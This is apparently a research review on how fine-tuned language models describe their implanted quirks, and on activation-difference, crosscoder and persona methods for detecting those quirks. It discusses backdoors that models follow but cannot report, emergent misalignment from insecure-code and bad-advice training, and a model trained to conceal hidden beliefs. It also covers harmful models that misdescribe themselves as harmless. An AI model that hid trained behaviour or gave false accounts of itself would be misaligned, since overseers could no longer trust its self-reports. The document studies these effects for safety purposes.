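Fine-tuning might instead have taught the models a general ability to introspect. If so, the vectors for risk and code should be at least somewhat similar. Bozoukov and colleagues trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on each behavior, and compared three versions of the risk vector with three of the code vector. The nine cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and most were close to zero. When they steered with a risk vector and asked about code, only 18 to 22 percent of answers counted as self-aware. When they steered with a code vector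 and asked about risk, only 10 or 11 percent did. Each vector seems specific to its own subject, which is consistent with it encoding a concept like risk rather than an ability to introspect.

The failure to transfer is the more convincing of these two results. Wang and colleagues retrained their vector for a single function several times from different random starting points, and the resulting vectors also had low similarities to one another. Two vectors can evidently do the same job while pointing in unrelated directions, so a low similarity between risk and code vectors is weak evidence about whether they share a mechanism. Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each risk vector the part it shared with a code vector, and self-description survived. But even with a similarity of −0.27, the removal leaves 96 percent of the vector's length, so self-description was almost certain to survive.

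It is also unclear whether the insecure-code vector carries the concept of insecure code or a broader one, such as harmfulness. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) supports the broader reading. The vectors it describes are average differences between a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, measured on the same prompts. Steering with them produces misbehavior far outside the training topic. But if training had strengthened a general concept of harmfulness, the model should presumably describe itself as harmful, and the insecure-code model that Weckauff and colleagues tested always said that it resembled the harmless AI system. Unless researchers can identify the concept before they question the model, the view is compatible with either answer.

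### Vectors that match no concept

The view also requires that the vector lead to something the model already had. For the coded cities and functions, one can estimate such a vector directly. If "City 12345" is London, one can take the model's average activations on "London" in many contexts and subtract its activations on the codename. Wang and colleagues found that adding this difference at the codename works well in early layers. But the vectors found by training look almost nothing like it, and they differ between training runs. If training simply located the model's existing representation, each run should find the same vector. A weaker version of the view could still be true, in which different vectors at an early layer lead to the same representation in later layers, but the experiments don't establish this.

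Wang and colleagues also could not read the city and function vectors with the logit lens. This isn't strong evidence against the view, because the logit lens compares a vector with output words, and these vectors come from earlier layers (layer 15 for Tokyo and layer 2 for the function 3x + 2), with more processing to follow. But it means that almost all the evidence for a recognizable concept comes from risk and caution.

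The backdoor task is a bigger problem. The model followed its trigger almost perfectly but could not report that it had one. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that one fixed vector could produce this conditional behavior, even though they added it whether or not the trigger was present. Their tentative explanation is based on attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a query, compares it with a key from every earlier token, and copies in information from the tokens whose keys match. The vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. If the trigger's information happens to point toward risk, this would push the model toward risk only when the trigger is present. The trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original queries at the last token throughout the model, which supports this explanation.

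If that explanation is right, the backdoor vector works more like an instruction about where to look than a representation of risk, caution or any other idea the model could put into words. A behavior can then fit into a single vector and still be hard to describe, so the simplicity of the change cannot be the whole reason models can describe their quirks. Wang and colleagues caution that their LoRA adapters failed at the same task, so the failure is not specific to steering vectors. The model may also have been too weak, since GPT-4o could sometimes tell that it had a backdoor.

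Some behaviors match no existing concept that training could amplify. Plunkett and colleagues gave each fictional shopper five random preference weights. No general idea in pretraining corresponds to these weights, yet GPT-4o could report them with some accuracy. A vector attached to each shopper's name might encode the weights, much as a vector at a codename can encode a function, but this would store new information rather than activate an existing concept.

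Image and video generators offer indirect evidence of what steering vectors can do when a model has to learn something new. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), constant steering vectors recovered the entire benefit of reinforcement learning on one model. When fine-tuning instead taught a model to draw fictional people it could not draw before, the vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in likeness, and LoRA adapters with the same number of parameters recovered more. Constant vectors seem to work best for bringing out what a model can already do.

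### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

All the mechanistic evidence for self-description through a single vector comes from LoRA adapters or from the vectors themselves. An adapter with few dimensions might favor a single direction because it can learn few others. Commercial developers may train every weight. The GPT-4o experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Treutlein and colleagues note that outside researchers cannot inspect its algorithm.

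LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke weight matrices down into singular vectors, the independent directions along which a matrix acts, ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing strong directions, while LoRA added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. The researchers call these new directions "intruder dimensions", and found them in a 7-billion-parameter model at LoRA ranks up to 256, but not at rank 2,048. Intruder dimensions are directions in the weights, not concepts in the activations, so one could still push the activations toward a familiar idea.

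In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, some with LoRA and some by updating every weight, and then asked them questions unrelated to code. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time and the fully fine-tuned ones 0.3 percent. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the shift in activations from training and a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. It was +0.17 for a rank-1 adapter, +0.05 at rank 64, and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so the fully fine-tuned model had moved slightly away from misalignment.

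Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the adapter's capacity. A small adapter cannot build dedicated machinery for writing insecure code, so it uses a general direction that helps a little. They found that this direction was already detectable before post-training, as the single-concept view requires. With more capacity, the model learns the narrow skill without relying on the general concept. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 1.3 percent at rank 64, while the model wrote insecure code somewhat more often. If this is right, the rank-1 experiments of Bozoukov and colleagues used the conditions under which a single concept is most likely to account for the model's behavior.

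The pattern has exceptions. When Drake and Eberstadt trained every weight on bad medical advice, about 22 percent of answers were misaligned, so full fine-tuning can also strengthen a general concept, at least when the training text is openly harmful. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, training on insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank.

Drake and Eberstadt measured misbehavior but did not ask their models to describe themselves. Asking the fully trained insecure-code model to do so would be a good test. If it wrote insecure code but could not say so, while the LoRA version could, that would be strong evidence that self-description depends on strengthening a general concept. If both could say so, the explanation would have to be something the two kinds of training share, or a narrower concept that both had strengthened, such as insecure code itself.

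## The view that repetitive data leaves a trace everywhere

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on 40,000 documents about baking cakes. The model predicts nearly every document better if it gives a higher probability to words about cakes and kitchens. It could learn to do this only in texts about baking or in all texts, and both work equally well during training because every training document is about baking. On the overfitting view, the model learns to do it in all texts, which fits the training data but makes the model worse on other text. The baking theme then stays active on almost any text, including a question about the model itself, and the answer reflects that theme. If this view is right, implanted quirks are easy to describe because researchers trained them in so narrowly, and other behavior may not be as easy to describe.

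A little algebra shows why narrow data would have this effect. Let p be the share of training text that has the theme. Let g be the average amount by which keeping the theme active lowers the model's loss (its prediction error) on that text, and c the average amount by which it raises the loss on other text. Keeping the theme active at all times then changes the average loss by

(1 − p)c − pg.

In the cake example p is 1, so c drops out. When the data include other text, the model gets a lower loss by activating the theme only where it is relevant, which changes the loss by −pg. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that mixing unrelated text into the data shrinks the trace.

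The single-concept view also involves a direction that is always active, but treats that direction as a trait, such as caution, that produces the behavior. An overfitted trace could contain anything the training examples share, including their topic and formatting. The trace could also disappear when the data become more varied, even if the behavior remains.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The main evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025, last revised March 2026). Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, requires the model from before and after fine-tuning but not the training data.

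Minder and colleagues run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage. At each position j, they subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all N passages:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σₓ [hⱼᶠᵗ(x) − hⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ(x)].

Differences that depend on a particular passage mostly average out, while differences that occur on every passage remain.

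The researchers next decode the five average vectors into tokens, using the logit lens and a related technique called Patchscope, which gave better results. For Patchscope, they give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They replace the model's activations at the question mark with the average difference, scaled to a suitable strength. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. Finally, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding the same vector at every token while it answers unrelated requests.

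One of their models was a copy of Gemma 3 1B trained on documents with false baking tips, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees Fahrenheit. Its most likely token under Patchscope was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52. A Korean word for "you" came second, and "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" ranked lower. When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began, "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

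Frequent words in the training data could explain this result, but not that of a second model, a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B. That model learned a preference for cats from number sequences that another model with the same preference had generated. Its training data consisted only of numbers, yet "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among its ten most likely tokens. When the researchers steered it and asked for the same joke, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

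They examined 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from documents, six gave harmful advice, six gave hints about a secret word in the game Taboo, and one was the cat-loving model. At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the type of organism and the model. Decoding either model's average activations without the subtraction produced far fewer relevant tokens. The three AI graders agreed only moderately on which tokens were relevant, but this difference held for all three.

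Most of these model organisms learned from documents that state the false facts outright, so they are weak evidence about models trained only on demonstrations of a behavior. The harmful-advice models are closer to that case.

### What an agent can infer from the trace

Someone who already knows what a model was trained on will easily see a meaning in tokens like "Culinary". Minder and colleagues therefore used an investigating agent, based on GPT-5, that did not know how any of the models had been trained. They gave it the decoded tokens and both steered and ordinary answers to 20 prompts, and let it put a few more prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A second AI model then graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents received only the ordinary answers and could also prompt the models.

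| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2 on a model trained on false facts, the agent only had to name the topic. On a harmful-advice model, it only had to name the topic or notice that the advice was bad. The trace therefore nearly always revealed what the training was about, but much less often the details.

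The chat-only result is also relevant to self-description. That agent could have used its 50 prompts to ask the models about themselves, yet it identified even the topic for only 39 percent of them. The Taboo models were an exception because they openly revealed the game. Most of the others had a readable trace but showed little sign of it in conversation. The test is somewhat unfair for the false-fact models, since nothing in particular would lead a model that has learned a wrong oven temperature to flag it as odd or mention it.

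In a harder test, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, the version from before any chat training. The difference then includes everything post-training changed, with the narrow training only the last part. For five false facts on each of two models, the agent's grades did not drop significantly, although the relevant tokens stood out less. A final round of uniform training evidently left a stronger trace in these averages than all the varied chat training before it. Minder and colleagues relate this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. They also found that chat training by itself leaves little or no readable trace.

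### Removing the trace

To test whether the trace is a form of overfitting, Minder and colleagues removed it and measured how well the model then predicted text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At each token, they kept the fine-tuned model's activations except along the direction of the trace, where they substituted the original model's:

h̃ = P hᵇᵃˢᵉ + (I − P) hᶠᵗ, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

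The matrix P extracts the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P extracts the rest. The formula can be rearranged as

h̃ = hᶠᵗ − P(hᶠᵗ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ),

so the operation takes away whatever fine-tuning added along this one direction and leaves every other change in place. The causal effect of the trace is the loss with the replacement minus the loss without it. A positive number means that the model predicts worse once the trace is gone.

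The researchers tested three models, each trained on three sets of false facts. Removing the trace raised the loss on the training documents in all three models, but lowered it on ordinary web text in the Qwen and Llama models. This is overfitting in those two models, because the trace improves predictions on the training data and worsens them elsewhere. A document about cakes contains the words that the trace makes more likely, so the model loses useful information without it. On a web page about football, those words rarely come next, so removing the trace leaves more probability for more plausible words.

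The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose loss on web text rose slightly. It rose about as much when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions, which they found by subtracting the original model's activations at random pairs of tokens. They think fine-tuning had changed this model so much that inserting any of the original model's activations disrupted it. For the other two models, replacing activations along the unrelated directions had almost no effect.

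The ablation supports the overfitting view, but it doesn't rule out the single-concept view. A general concept of caution would presumably give the same result, because it would help on data where the cautious answer is always right and hurt on most other text.

A better way to separate the two is to train a quirk that depends on context. *How to train your model organism* includes such a case, though it was designed to measure how natural model organisms are. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to make biased clinical choices, such as giving lower doses to Asian patients. For each bias, the data had 1,500 cases where the bias applied and 500 where it did not, so p was 0.75 and a tendency that was always active would have been wrong a quarter of the time. The Activation Difference Lens found almost nothing. Without unrelated chat data in the mix, every training recipe scored at least 0.989 on a scale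 where 1 means no relevant tokens. Models trained on cake documents scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but they were built on a different and much smaller model.

No medical words appeared, even though every clinical example was a medical question. Training scored only the model's choice of answer, and a general tendency toward medical words doesn't help it choose between two doses. Narrow data apparently leave a trace only if some constant tendency improves the predictions that training scores.

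### The same trace in other measurements

The trace also shows in a model's output probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, they calculate

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥᶠᵗ(x) − ℓᵥᵇᵃˢᵉ(x),

where ℓ is the logit. In a typical run, they take the first 30 positions of 1,000 unrelated passages, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count how often each token makes the list. A rise can be far too small to change what the model writes and still show up in the count. On models trained on false facts, this method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, whether or not the training data included unrelated text.

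One of Kocher and colleagues' models had learned two sets of false facts, one about cakes and one about comments in Python code. When they grouped the tokens that tended to rise together, they found a group about baking, a group about code, and a third that was almost entirely fragments in capital letters. The capitals came from the headings in the synthetic documents. A general concept of baking would not include them, so this trace contains accidental features of the data, as the overfitting view predicts.

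They also examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. Tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs rose on unrelated text, including "chocolate", from a belief that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin", from a belief about that programming language. The most frequent tokens were forms of "AI", the theme that all 52 shared. But the trace varied with the text. Words for colors appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and one of the hidden beliefs concerned color words in Spanish answers.

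A third approach looks for the trace among learned features. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs the activations of two models from the few features that are active at each token. Each feature has one vector for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model, so a large difference in their lengths marks something that fine-tuning changed. Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow fine-tuning because the changes are small and the features shared by both models take up the available slots. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve some features for differences and add a penalty for reconstructing the difference badly:

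L = ‖Δ − (Wᶠᵗ − Wᵇᵃˢᵉ)z‖².

Here Δ is the difference in activations, z is the activity of the reserved features, and the two matrices hold the features' vectors for each model. The method found features that controlled the trained behavior in all ten organisms tested, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. As a check, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of a model. The relative length of every reserved feature stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference, so the method did not produce a false trace.

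They then used the features to steer the original models, which had never seen the fine-tuning data. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450 degrees, but it endorsed the claim when steered with the cake feature. The features from harmful-advice models were less tied to their topics. Steering with the feature from the bad medical advice model often produced risky financial suggestions, so that feature is more like a general concept than a trace of medical text. Each of the two views may therefore be right about different organisms.

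Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a separately trained model to turn activation differences into sentences. On models trained on harmful advice, an agent given these sentences earned an average grade of 2.67, compared with 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens and 1.80 with chat alone. On the Taboo models, the secret word was usually easiest to recover at positions before the user's message, where the model had read only formatting tokens and a stock instruction to be helpful.

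But the strength of the trace varied widely. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the Taboo models' activations, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts. The median shift was between 0.09 and 0.18 on neutral prompts and between 0.26 and 0.72 on prompts about the game. Fine-tuning thus changes these models everywhere, but three to five times as much where the trained behavior is relevant.

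### From a readable trace to a self-report

Researchers may be able to read a trace that the model cannot report. They can compare the fine-tuned model with the original and average over thousands of passages. The fine-tuned model has no copy of the original's activations to subtract from its own, and when it answers a question, the trace is mixed with everything else it computes. Researchers could still read the trace in the model trained to hide its 52 beliefs, so a trace can be readable even when the model does not disclose what it learned.

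Patchscope partly links the trace to self-description, because the fine-tuned model itself turns the vector into a word like "Culinary". It does so only when researchers insert the vector alone, at a well-chosen strength, into a prompt that calls for repetition. Even then, the model usually names only a topic. To say "I give false advice about cakes", it would also need to represent that the advice is false and that it gives this advice itself.

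The cat-loving model comes closer to a self-report. When Kassem and colleagues suppressed the cat feature and asked the model to name its favorite animal, it said it had none. When they added the feature to the original model, it expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The feature therefore affects what the model says about itself, but naming cats as a favorite is also the behavior that training instilled, so the experiment can't separate describing a preference from having one.

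Making risky choices and writing insecure code are easier to separate from self-reports, because doing either is different from reporting it. Bozoukov and colleagues showed that constant vectors extracted from fine-tuned models are enough to produce the self-report, but not that the self-report depends on an overfitted trace. To test this, researchers could apply Minder and colleagues' ablation while the model answers questions about itself. If the model still wrote insecure code but no longer called it insecure, the trace would be the source of the self-report. Researchers could also train several models to show a quirk equally often, with traces of different strengths, and check whether the models with stronger traces describe the quirk better.

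This view explains why Wang and colleagues' backdoor model could not report its backdoor, since neither constant risk-taking nor constant caution would have helped it on all of its training data. It explains much less well how GPT-4o could report the preference weights of Plunkett and colleagues' fictional shoppers. Those weights were random, so any tendency common to all the shoppers would have averaged out to almost nothing. GPT-4o must have drawn on something more specific than a theme that was active all the time.

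## The view that the behavior joins the model's self-concept

In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, each set of preference weights belonged to a named character, and GPT-4o kept a hundred of them distinct. Language models get a lot of practice at tracking characters, because predicting a novel or an online argument requires representing who is speaking and what that person is like. On the persona view, an AI assistant is another such character, so fine-tuning on gambles or insecure code changes how the model represents the assistant. When someone asks the assistant about itself, the model then answers as the changed character would.

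Such an answer can be accurate even if the model has no access to its own workings. A novelist who has made a character reckless can work out what the character will do in a casino and say in a job interview. The character's words and actions may not match, since a reckless character might claim to be prudent.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic set out this idea in detail, though they do not claim to have originated it. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

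One can write this reasoning as Bayes' rule. Let C₁ be a careless or malicious assistant and C₂ a competent, honest one, and let the training data D consist of prompts xᵢ with responses yᵢ. Then

P(C₁ | D) / P(C₂ | D) = [P(C₁) / P(C₂)] × ∏ᵢ [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, C₁) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, C₂)].

Suppose the odds start at a million to one against C₁, and each insecure program is twice as likely to come from C₁ as from C₂. Twenty examples bring the odds to about even, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples. If half of the examples favored C₂ just as strongly, the odds would stay the same. Gradient descent doesn't do this calculation, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show why uniform data could change a self-concept quickly.

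False self-descriptions are some of the best evidence for the view. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Such statements are easy to explain if the model draws on human characters when it describes the Assistant. They also show that a self-description can fit the character but be wrong about the system.

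### Finding personas in the activations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers looked for such characters inside GPT-4o (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; not the Wang and colleagues who studied risk). They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features as a crosscoder does, but for a single model. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, assuming that the important concepts form during pretraining, and obtained 2.1 million features.

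They then ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Several of the others related to sarcasm.

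Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the trait instead. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the method, one prompts a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and records its activations h in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines the persona vector as the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h | trait shown) − mean(h | trait suppressed).

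Steering with v strengthens or weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and in further analyses for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. The vectors also predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality. Fine-tuning tends to shift several traits at once.

The OpenAI result also holds in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compares four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas became stronger, while features for the assistant's identity became weaker. One would expect that weakening if training changes the model's self-concept.

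Most of these experiments measured misbehavior and did not ask the models to describe themselves. The closest thing to a self-description is in work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who also read the private reasoning that o3-mini writes before it answers. The original model's reasoning often included reminders that it was ChatGPT. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice or insecure code, the reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" instead, although nobody had asked the model about its identity.

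### Why a new character is easier to learn than a narrow rule

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing in any other way. Wang and colleagues suggest that its persona changes because a misaligned persona already makes bad advice more likely, so strengthening that persona lowers the training loss right away. The same persona is linked to broader misbehavior, which therefore increases too. Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, which supports this explanation because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. The researchers conclude that the broad change must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

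Beckmann and Butlin add that a few thousand insecure programs can't plausibly teach a model whom an evil character would invite to dinner, so that knowledge must already be in the weights, and fine-tuning makes it accessible. They also cite experiments in which shifting a persona direction gave gradient descent a steeper path and a lower loss than learning the narrow behavior did.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the idea by blocking this route. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same responses twice, once after a prompt calling the speaker reckless and once after one calling the speaker cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarized these differences with four directions out of 5,120. The overlap between areas averaged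 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. But removing the persona directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment did not show that the model could learn that behavior without the persona. These results all come from one model.

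Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, and misalignment increased. If the effect came from an overfitted trace of the topic, variety should have weakened it. On the persona view, bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one. But all the data still suggested the same kind of character, unlike ordinary training data.

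### One model, several characters

If self-description is knowledge about a character, a model should be able to learn different things about itself and about others. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) initially found that their models also attributed their own traits to other people. When asked about "my friend Lucy", a model trained on gambles tended to call her risk-seeking too, though less strongly than it did itself.

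They then added questions about what six other people would choose, paired with the answers GPT-4o had given before fine-tuning. The spillover almost disappeared, but the model still described itself as risk-seeking. It also stopped attributing a taste for risk to people who were not in the added data, such as Freddie Mercury. A few contrasting examples were apparently enough for the model to learn that it differed from people in general.

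A second experiment gave two characters different secret words in the game Make Me Say. In half the conversations, the model played as its usual self and steered the user toward one word, such as "bark". In the other half, a system prompt told it to simulate an invented character, "Quanta-Lingua", and it steered the user toward "ring". The researchers trained five models this way and five with the words swapped. When asked about either character, the models usually gave the right word, and were about equally accurate for both.

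When the researchers asked whether "you" or Quanta-Lingua was more likely to steer a conversation toward a given word, the models gave the correct answer a probability of 0.82. A harder version replaced the wrong option with a tempting fake name, such as "RingBot" for the word "ring". The models then gave Quanta-Lingua 0.40 when it was correct, but gave "you" only 0.18 when that was correct. GPT-4o without the training gave 0.01 in both cases.

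So the models learned about Quanta-Lingua more easily than about themselves. Betley and colleagues suspect that this is because the models had preconceptions about themselves and almost none about Quanta-Lingua. Those preconceptions are the prior odds in the Bayesian formula. This result is a problem for any account that treats self-knowledge as special, because the self here was simply a character whose description was harder to revise.

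Whether a behavior reaches the usual assistant depends on the character under which the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each on one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, and under one of 15 system prompts. They measured narrowness as the behavior's frequency under the training prompt minus its average frequency under other prompts. Prompts that moved the original model's activations further from their default state tended to produce narrower behaviors, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

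Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, which brought the two personas closer together. When they then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt, narrowness fell from 26.0 points to 5.6. This may explain how the goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality. It also suggests that a model will claim a behavior as its own only if it learned that behavior close to its default persona, but the researchers did not ask their models to describe themselves.

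*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to act as a character can produce fluent performances while barely changing what the model internally treats as true. Emergent misalignment changes what the model treats as true broadly, well beyond the training topic. This makes it more likely that a misaligned model's self-description reflects a real change rather than a role.

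### Self-ratings after realignment

If self-ratings come from a character, they should recover when training restores the character. Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4.1 models on correct trivia answers or secure code, depending on what had misaligned them. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on scales from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Intentions are the actions the models said they would prefer.

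| Models | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Stated intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Misaligned | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | Realigned | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Code | Misaligned | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Code | Realigned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Every measure fell, so the self-ratings changed in the right direction. But in the trivia models, self-ratings fell by 77 percent while measured harmfulness fell by only 39 percent. Much of that difference comes from the small models, mini and nano. The full-size model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, which implies that theirs still averaged about 0.56. Their self-ratings also fell, so they described themselves as better behaved than they were. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten replies to each question.

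The persona view can explain this if the 800 correct trivia answers restored the model's picture of the assistant faster than its behavior. Something similar may have happened in the OpenAI experiments, where about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in an insecure-code model to 0.1 percent. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent, but the model retrained this way remained more likely to write insecure code. If a model's self-description depends on its character, that model should call itself trustworthy and might even call its code secure.

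### Harmful models that identify as harmless

Weckauff and colleagues found a larger mismatch between behavior and self-description among the six harmful models they questioned. The insecure-code, security and legal models identified with a harmless AI system, so the researchers call them "inverted-persona" models. They call the financial, medical and sports models, which identified with a harmful system, "coherent-persona" models.

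The same split appeared when each model saw one of its own replies next to a synthetic alternative and had to say which it was more likely to write. The financial model chose its own reply 99 percent of the time when that reply was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model chose its own reply 97 percent of the time when it was harmless and 14 percent of the time when it was very harmful. Each model tended to choose the reply that fit its picture of itself, and neither seems to have recognized its own writing.

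That supports the idea of a self-image, but it also means the self-image is a poor guide to behavior. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent a new persona will be. Fiction is full of villains who think they are good, so the view is consistent with both a harmful model that admits its faults and one that denies them. To make a prediction, it would have to specify in advance which datasets produce which kind of character.

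Another experiment separated self-description from behavior more directly. The researchers trained models first on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful medical, sports or financial advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models that had only the harmful training, though they gave harmful answers about as often. When the harmful training came first, the consciousness data lowered both measures, but data in which the assistant denies being conscious lowered harmful answers by a similar amount. Talking about being an AI may therefore have been enough to reinforce the original assistant.

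### Damaged characters, or no characters

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent characters in general. They had models from four families play 100 different people and answer each question in a moral values questionnaire ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 73 percent after training on insecure code, and 48 percent after training on secure code.

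Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Across the four families, the researchers' measure of consistency fell by 75 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60 percent after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the insecure code. The models did not simply become less capable, since their scores on a broad knowledge test did not detectably fall, and GPT-4o still answered all 300 items correctly when asked to look up numbers in a table.

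Costa and Vicente think that collapse and a shift toward a darker character happen together. The distinction matters for interpreting self-reports. If a damaged model also swings between extremes when it rates itself, an average of 0.4 might come from a mixture of confident zeros and confident ones, and would not mean that the model sees itself as moderately misaligned. This remains a conjecture about the default assistant, because they tested role-played characters.

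Other researchers doubt that a persona is needed to explain emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used only the original model to predict which prompts would make fine-tuned models misbehave. For 822 real user prompts, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted a model to be evil, distance made no difference, which is closer to what a wholesale change of character should produce.

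They also rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same content, which caused much less misalignment. This may partly explain Weckauff and colleagues' two groups. Asking a model what sort of AI it is looks more like a request for advice than a programming task, so advice data should affect the answer more. But the security and legal models misbehaved on a wide range of questions and still never identified with the harmful system. Distance from the training data can't easily explain why the misbehavior spread so widely without extending to self-identification.

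A weaker form of the persona view, in which training shifts the character most in situations like those in the data, may be compatible with Li and colleagues' result. This version would predict less, and a questioner would have to ask the model about itself in a context close to the training examples to get a useful answer.

### Telling a character from a concept

A persona vector is a direction in activation space, so the persona view and the single-concept view overlap. They differ over whether the direction represents a concept such as risk, which can apply to anyone, or a persona, which belongs to the speaker. The plain risk experiment favors the single-concept view, because training the model to gamble also changed what it said about Lucy. The steering vectors for risk would have this effect if they simply made risk more prominent in every answer.

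The experiments with several characters favor the persona view. A constant push toward "bark" can't explain why the same model gives "ring" for Quanta-Lingua. The model must link each word to its character. Still, both results may hold for the same model, since nothing in training restricts a behavior to the model itself unless the data include someone who behaves differently, and most quirk datasets don't.

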